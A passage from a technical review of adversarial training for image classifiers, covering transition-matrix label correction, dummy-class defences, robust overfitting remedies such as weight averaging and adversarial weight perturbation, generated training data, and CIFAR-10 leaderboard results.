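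The losses allow this because the transition network takes the whole image as input and can minimise its loss by classifying the image and putting the natural label in every row. If all three rows in the cat example were (1, 0, 0), the final answer would be "cat" whatever the target network predicted. Some of this is unavoidable, because the target network predicts "dog" both for a real dog and for a cat that an attack has disguised as a dog, and the transition network has to distinguish the two to choose the right second row.

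Nothing in the second loss ties the target network's outputs to their class names either. If z_k is the target network's raw output for class k, and ŷ_y the final probability of the natural label, then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial z_k}=h_k\Big(1-\frac{T_{ky}}{\hat y_y}\Big)$$

for a single image. In the cat example, the gradients for cat, dog and truck are −0.040, −0.047 and +0.087. The update raises the target network's output for "dog" slightly more than its output for "cat", even though the picture shows a cat. Both rows lead to the right final answer, so the loss has no preference for the one with the right name.

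The transition network doesn't seem to account for all of the system's accuracy under attack, however. When Zhou and colleagues combined the jointly trained transition network with a VGG-19 that had never trained on attacks, accuracy under PGD was 11.71%, compared with 44.83% for the original pair. Changing the target network would have made no difference if every row of the matrix had been the same. Most likely, the two networks share the classification, and the target network's outputs serve as a code that the transition network learned to decode during joint training. Fine-tuning the transition network for the VGG-19 raised accuracy to 33.26%.

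One could test how much the transition network contributes on its own by replacing the target network's prediction with equal probabilities for all classes and measuring the accuracy of the final answer.

The correction appears strongest when the attacker ignores the matrix. Zhou and colleagues froze an ordinary classifier with 88.98% standard accuracy and trained only the transition network, on images made to fool that classifier. PGD and AutoAttack each reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, but the matrix restored it to 81.07% under PGD and 79.90% under AutoAttack. Here the target network does classify clean images correctly, as the theory assumes. But the attacks ignore the transition network, so these results are not evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows about it.

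Zhou and colleagues also use the matrix to detect attacks. They check the diagonal entry for the class that the target network predicts. A high value means the matrix leaves the predicted label unchanged, and a low value suggests an attack. This makes sense for a target network that is accurate on clean images, but the jointly trained network's predictions would need correction on most clean images.

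### No measurement of robust overfitting

All of these results come from the last checkpoint, after 100 epochs of training with tenfold drops in the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90. Zhou and colleagues chose not to report the best checkpoint, so the gap between the two can't be calculated, and the results don't show whether MAN reduces robust overfitting.

If MAN reduces overfitting, it should improve results at the last checkpoint, where plain adversarial training has already declined. On CIFAR-10, MAN gained 0.42 points there under AutoAttack. In experiments by Chengyu Dong and colleagues, which used a different training set-up, automatically tuned teacher labels gained more than seven points at the same stage.

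There is also little reason to expect MAN to prevent memorisation. MAN treats the label copied from the clean image as correct, whereas Dong's team treats it as partly wrong. MAN's final output must still give that label a probability of 1 to bring the loss to zero, and the transition network adds a second set of parameters that can memorise individual images.

A matrix in the usual direction would fit the label-noise account better. It would give the probability of each copied label given the class that an attacked image now resembles. Forward correction could then train the network to predict that class by passing its prediction through the matrix before comparing it with the copied label. Estimating the matrix would require knowing how people see the attacked training images, which can't be determined from the copied labels.

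### Later work on label flips

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples Via Modeling Adversarial Noise*, kept the image-dependent matrix and added a constraint meant to make the matrix itself robust to attack. They report better accuracy against several attacks and good detection of attacked images. The target is the natural label, as in the original method.

Other methods count label flips but don't use them to correct labels. In *Improving Adversarial Training from the Perspective of Class-Flipping Distribution*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded which wrong classes the images of each class flip to. For each class, their method aims the training attacks at the most common wrong class and adjusts the perturbation radius according to how often that flip occurs. MAN would put this information into a matrix instead.

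*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) proves an upper bound on the robust error of the worst class. The bound depends partly on the spectral norm of a confusion matrix, which counts how often a network under attack mistakes each class for each other class. The spectral norm is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. The method is designed to keep this norm small during training to protect the weakest classes.

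The method most similar to MAN's output correction, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, uses a fixed rule instead of a learned matrix. They compared four adversarial training methods and found that, for more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, either all four withstood the attack or none did. They concluded that requiring a network to put an attacked image in the same class as the clean one may be too strict.

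Their method, DUCAT, therefore adds a "dummy" class for each original class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. In training, the label for a clean cat image puts most of its probability on "cat", and the label for an attacked one puts most on "dummy cat". Each label also gives some probability to the other class in the pair, because a strict separation could make the network memorise the particular attack used in training. At test time, DUCAT converts "dummy cat" back to "cat". This conversion amounts to a 20-by-10 transition matrix of 0s and 1s that is the same for every image.

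An attack designed only to lower the output for "cat" tends to push the image into "dummy cat", which the program also counts as correct. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attacked both classes at once and cut the measured robust accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%.

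## How label remedies compare with weight averaging, flatter minima and more data

Some remedies for robust overfitting keep the hard labels and change the network's weights or the training images. Soft labels are worth using only if they work better than these remedies or improve results when combined with them.

A remedy can improve the last checkpoint by raising the peak in robust accuracy, by preventing the decline after it, or both. The two effects add up exactly:

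$$\text{gain at last checkpoint}=\text{gain at best checkpoint}+\text{reduction in overfitting gap}$$

Early stopping already avoids the decline, so anyone who keeps the best checkpoint benefits only from a higher peak.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights θ′ are an average of the weights θ that the network has had during training. A common version updates the copy after every training step:

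$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Individual updates move the weights back and forth, and averaging cancels much of this movement. The averaged copy of the weights needs no gradients of its own, so it adds very little computation.

Wu and colleagues, whose ADR method uses a weight-averaged copy of the network to label images, also tested weight averaging with hard labels. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 48.81% to 49.93% and of a WRN-34-10 from 52.12% to 53.97%. Standard accuracy rose by 1.2 points in the smaller network and fell by 1.7 in the larger one. These figures are for the best checkpoint only, so they don't show whether averaging prevents the decline in robust accuracy later in training.

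This moving average probably can't prevent robust overfitting because it covers only about half an epoch, so it soon contains only weights from after the peak. Experiments by Chengyu Dong and colleagues support this. They started with Tianlong Chen and colleagues' combination of two teachers, fixed label settings and weight averaging, which left a gap of only 0.09 points. When they switched to a moving average with τ = 0.999, which covers less than three epochs, the gap grew to about one point and the best accuracy fell from 49.98% to 49.00%. With automatically chosen label settings, the gap stayed at 0.1 points or less with either kind of averaging.

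### Flatter minima through weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) looks for a flat minimum, where the weights can change slightly without raising the loss much. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which introduced the method, measures flatness by moving the weights in a random direction, generating new adversarial examples against the altered network, and recording how much the loss rises. In plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18, the loss landscape stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then grew steadily sharper as the gap between training and test accuracy widened.

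This is only a correlation, so AWP tests it by flattening the loss directly. With ρ(w) for the average loss on attacked images, the objective is

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\rho(w+v)$$

Here v is a change to the weights, and its size in each layer l can be at most γ times the size of that layer's weights. The limit has to be relative because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged.

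Each training step finds v much as MLCAT does for small-loss images, but for the whole batch, and applies the gradient at w + v to the original weights:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\rho(w+v)$$

where η is the learning rate. This adds about 8% to the training time. The direction matters a great deal. Changes of half a percent were enough for AWP, while random changes had to be at least 60% as large as the weights to flatten the loss at all, and by then they were lowering robust accuracy.

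The theoretical argument for AWP is much weaker than the experiments. It uses a bound on the error of a network whose weights contain random noise, with n training images and a failure probability δ. If the noise in each weight has standard deviation α‖w‖, the bound includes the term

$$4\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}$$

(The paper prints 1/(2α), but the divergence between the two Gaussian distributions is 1/(2α²).) An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if this term is below 1. For 50,000 images, that requires α to be at least 0.0127. In a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, the noise would then be about 42 times as long as the weight vector, and no network would work with that much noise.

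Under 20-step PGD, AWP reduced a ResNet-18's overfitting gap from 6.4 points to 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and from 8.9 to 3.3 on SVHN, and raised peak robust accuracy by 3.5 and 5.8 points, respectively. Flattening the loss too much can lower robust accuracy. At γ = 0.02, the loss was flattest and the gap between training and test accuracy was smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also found that small perturbations raise the best robust accuracy somewhat and large ones lower it, and concluded that AWP helps mainly by suppressing overfitting.

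### The remedies side by side

The table covers ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested with AutoAttack. It lists each team by first author and gives the number of training epochs where known. The last column gives the gain, in percentage points, at the best checkpoint over the same team's plain adversarial training.

| Team | Method | Changes labels? | Best | Last | Gap | Gain at best |
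|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daiwei Yu (200) | Plain | No | 47.7% | 40.2% | 7.5 | – |
| | Label smoothing | Yes | 48.4% | 44.6% | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| | AWP | No | 50.6% | 49.9% | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| | SGLR | Yes | 51.2% | 50.2% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Chengyu Dong (160) | Plain | No | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.9 | – |
| | Robust teacher, fixed settings | Yes | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| | Robust teacher, automatic settings | Yes | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.3 | 1.7 |
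| | Two teachers and averaging, fixed | Yes | 49.98% | 49.89% | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| | Two teachers and averaging, automatic | Yes | 50.03% | 50.05% | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Yinpeng Dong | Plain | No | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.9 | – |
| | Label smoothing | Yes | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| | Co-teaching | No | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| | Self-adaptive training | Yes | 50.21% | 49.73% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| | Two teachers and averaging | Yes | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.6 | 2.7 |
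| | Temporal ensembling | Yes | 50.59% | 49.62% | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Wu (200) | Plain | No | 48.81% | 43.19% | 5.6 | – |
| | ADR | Yes | 50.38% | 47.18% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Jingfeng Zhang (120) | Plain | No | 48.09% | 43.30% | 4.8 | – |
| | Label smoothing | Yes | 48.60% | 43.44% | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| | NoiLIn | Yes | 48.74% | 47.93% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Chaojian Yu | Plain | No | 47.99% | 42.08% | 5.9 | – |
| | AWP | No | 49.94% | 49.69% | 0.3 | 2.0 |
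| | MLCAT, weight perturbation | No | 50.70% | 50.32% | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Wang | Plain | No | 47.51% | 42.31% | 5.2 | – |
| | ReBAT | No | 51.13% | 51.22% | −0.1 | 3.6 |

MAN is missing from this comparison because its results cover only the last checkpoint, and DPLS is missing because its available results are for a larger network. NRAT's AutoAttack figures are too doubtful to include.

Most of the improvement at the last checkpoint comes from narrowing the gap between the best and last checkpoints. SGLR improves the last checkpoint by 10.0 points, with 6.5 from the smaller gap and 3.5 from the higher peak. In the same experiments, AWP gains 6.8 points from the smaller gap and 2.9 from the higher peak. NoiLIn closes nearly the whole gap but raises the peak by only 0.7 points, so it offers little to someone who already uses early stopping.

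Comparisons between teams are unreliable because the best accuracy of plain adversarial training varies by 1.5 points from team to team, about as much as the gain from ADR or a robust teacher. The gap under plain training is smallest in the 120-epoch runs and largest in one of the 200-epoch sets. The other 200-epoch set has a gap close to that of the 160-epoch runs, so training length explains only part of the variation in the gap.

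Label and non-label remedies perform similarly within a single team's results, where SGLR beats AWP by 0.6 points at the best checkpoint and 0.3 at the last. Across the whole table, SGLR is slightly ahead of ReBAT at the best checkpoint (51.2% compared with 51.13%), but ReBAT is a point ahead at the last. ReBAT keeps the hard labels, although its penalty acts much like a soft label.

Daiwei Yu and colleagues' comparison mixes results from Chengyu Dong's fixed and automatic settings in the row for a robust teacher. The correct standard accuracies for the automatic settings are 84.26% and 84.47%. The mixed row hides that, at the best checkpoint, the automatic settings have 1.4 points higher standard accuracy than SGLR, while SGLR is about two points more robust. The comparison also includes a 160-epoch result among 200-epoch ones.

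The correct standard accuracies for the automatic settings are 84.26% and 84.47%. At the best checkpoint, their standard accuracy is 1.4 points higher than SGLR's, but SGLR is about two points more robust. The mixed row hides this accuracy difference. The comparison also mixes a 160-epoch result with 200-epoch ones.

### Which remedies add up

Wu and colleagues combined ADR's soft labels with weight averaging and AWP. The table shows how many points of AutoAttack accuracy ADR added in each case.

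| Dataset, network and training method | ADR alone | Added to averaging | Added to averaging and AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, plain | 1.57 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 0.92 | 0.18 | −0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, plain | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, plain | 1.92 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, TRADES | 1.71 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10, plain | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
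| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, plain | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, TRADES | 1.82 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-34-10, plain | 1.09 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

On CIFAR-10, the benefits of these remedies largely overlap. ADR's gain shrinks to half a point or less when it is combined with averaging and AWP, and becomes negative with TRADES. Gains of 0.1 or 0.2 points are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Wu and colleagues suggest that TRADES already trains the network towards a softened target, its own prediction on the clean image, so soft labels add less.

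ADR's overlap with weight averaging is unsurprising, since its labels come from an averaged copy of the network. ADR also flattens the loss, as AWP does, so the two methods may limit memorisation in similar ways.

Soft labels add more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, at least in the smaller network. This may be because these datasets have 100 and 200 classes, so more of the wrong classes resemble a given image, and a soft label can indicate which ones.

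### Augmentation and generated images

Data augmentation alters the training images at random so that the network rarely sees the same picture twice. Rice and colleagues found that cutout and mixup were no better than early stopping, and *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports the same. Later methods did better. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) compared several augmentations and found that combining parts of different images worked best. They reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside data, 2.93 points above the previous record. One such method, CutMix, pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the areas, so it also produces soft labels.

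For ResNet-18 networks trained without extra images, the highest AutoAttack accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard is 52.48%, from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), which is higher than any result in the comparison table. The leaderboard gives one figure per network, so it doesn't show the overfitting gap or how much of the gain comes from augmentation.

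Extra images raise peak robust accuracy much more. Researchers can collect unlabelled photographs and label them with an ordinary classifier, or generate new images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures. The table gives the lowest known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three sets of leaderboard entries.

| Network | 1 million generated images (2021) | 100 million (2021) | 20 or 50 million from newer diffusion models (2023) |
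|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.66% | 58.50% | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 63.38% | 67.31% (20 million) |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% | 70.69% (50 million) |

A ResNet-18 trained with a million generated images is about eight or nine points more robust than one given plain adversarial training, while the best remedy in the comparison table gained 3.6 points. Some of the larger gain comes from differences in the training recipes. Using a hundred times as many images added only two to three points, while newer diffusion models added about four more with fewer images, so image quality seems to matter more than quantity.

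Extra data should also reduce memorisation. Wu and colleagues trained with a million generated images, which made up three quarters of each batch, for the equivalent of 400 epochs of CIFAR-100. The network saw each generated image about 15 times and each real image about 100 times, down from 200 times in their ordinary runs. They also cite an earlier finding that half a million extra photographs with machine-made labels eliminated robust overfitting.

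Other remedies can still help when there is more data, but they help less. AWP raised the best AutoAttack accuracy of wide networks on CIFAR-10 by 3.1 points when added to TRADES, but by only 0.5 points when added to a method that already used extra unlabelled images.

On CIFAR-100, Wu's combination of ADR, weight averaging and AWP reached 28.50% accuracy with a ResNet-18, the same as an earlier method achieved with a million generated images. Adding generated images to the combination raised accuracy to 29.59%. The gain was smaller for a WRN-34-10, from 31.60% to 32.19%. Soft labels can therefore make up for missing data on CIFAR-100, but no method in the comparison table comes close to doing so on CIFAR-10.

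### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the five leading CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench all relied on generated images:

| Rank | Entry | Generated images | AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | MeanSparse, added to the network above | 300 million | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 71.59% | 71.59% |
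| 4 | *Robust Principles*, modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 70.69% |

None of the entries is newer than 2024. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, seemed to set a record under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowered its accuracy below the original network's. The leading CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy and also uses 50 million generated images.

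The leaderboard lists generated images, network design or MeanSparse as the source of these results, not soft labels. It doesn't list every training setting, so some of the networks may also use mild label smoothing. Soft labels are more prominent among methods without extra data. The WRN-34-20 that Chen and Lee trained on soft labels has 57.71% robust accuracy, close to the 58.09% that the best entry reaches with the same architecture and no extra images.

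Larger networks don't solve robust overfitting on their own. In Chengyu Dong's experiments without extra data, the robust overfitting gap was about as large for a WRN-34-10 as for a ResNet-18. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) again showed plain adversarial training overfitting. Even the largest networks it tested could not learn every image robustly on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

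It is harder to say whether robust overfitting persists with tens of millions of generated images. The effect should be small, because each generated image rarely recurs in training and memorising it helps little, but the real images still recur many times. Comparing robust accuracy at the best and last checkpoints of the training runs behind RobustBench's leading entries would settle the question, but RobustBench publishes only one result per network.
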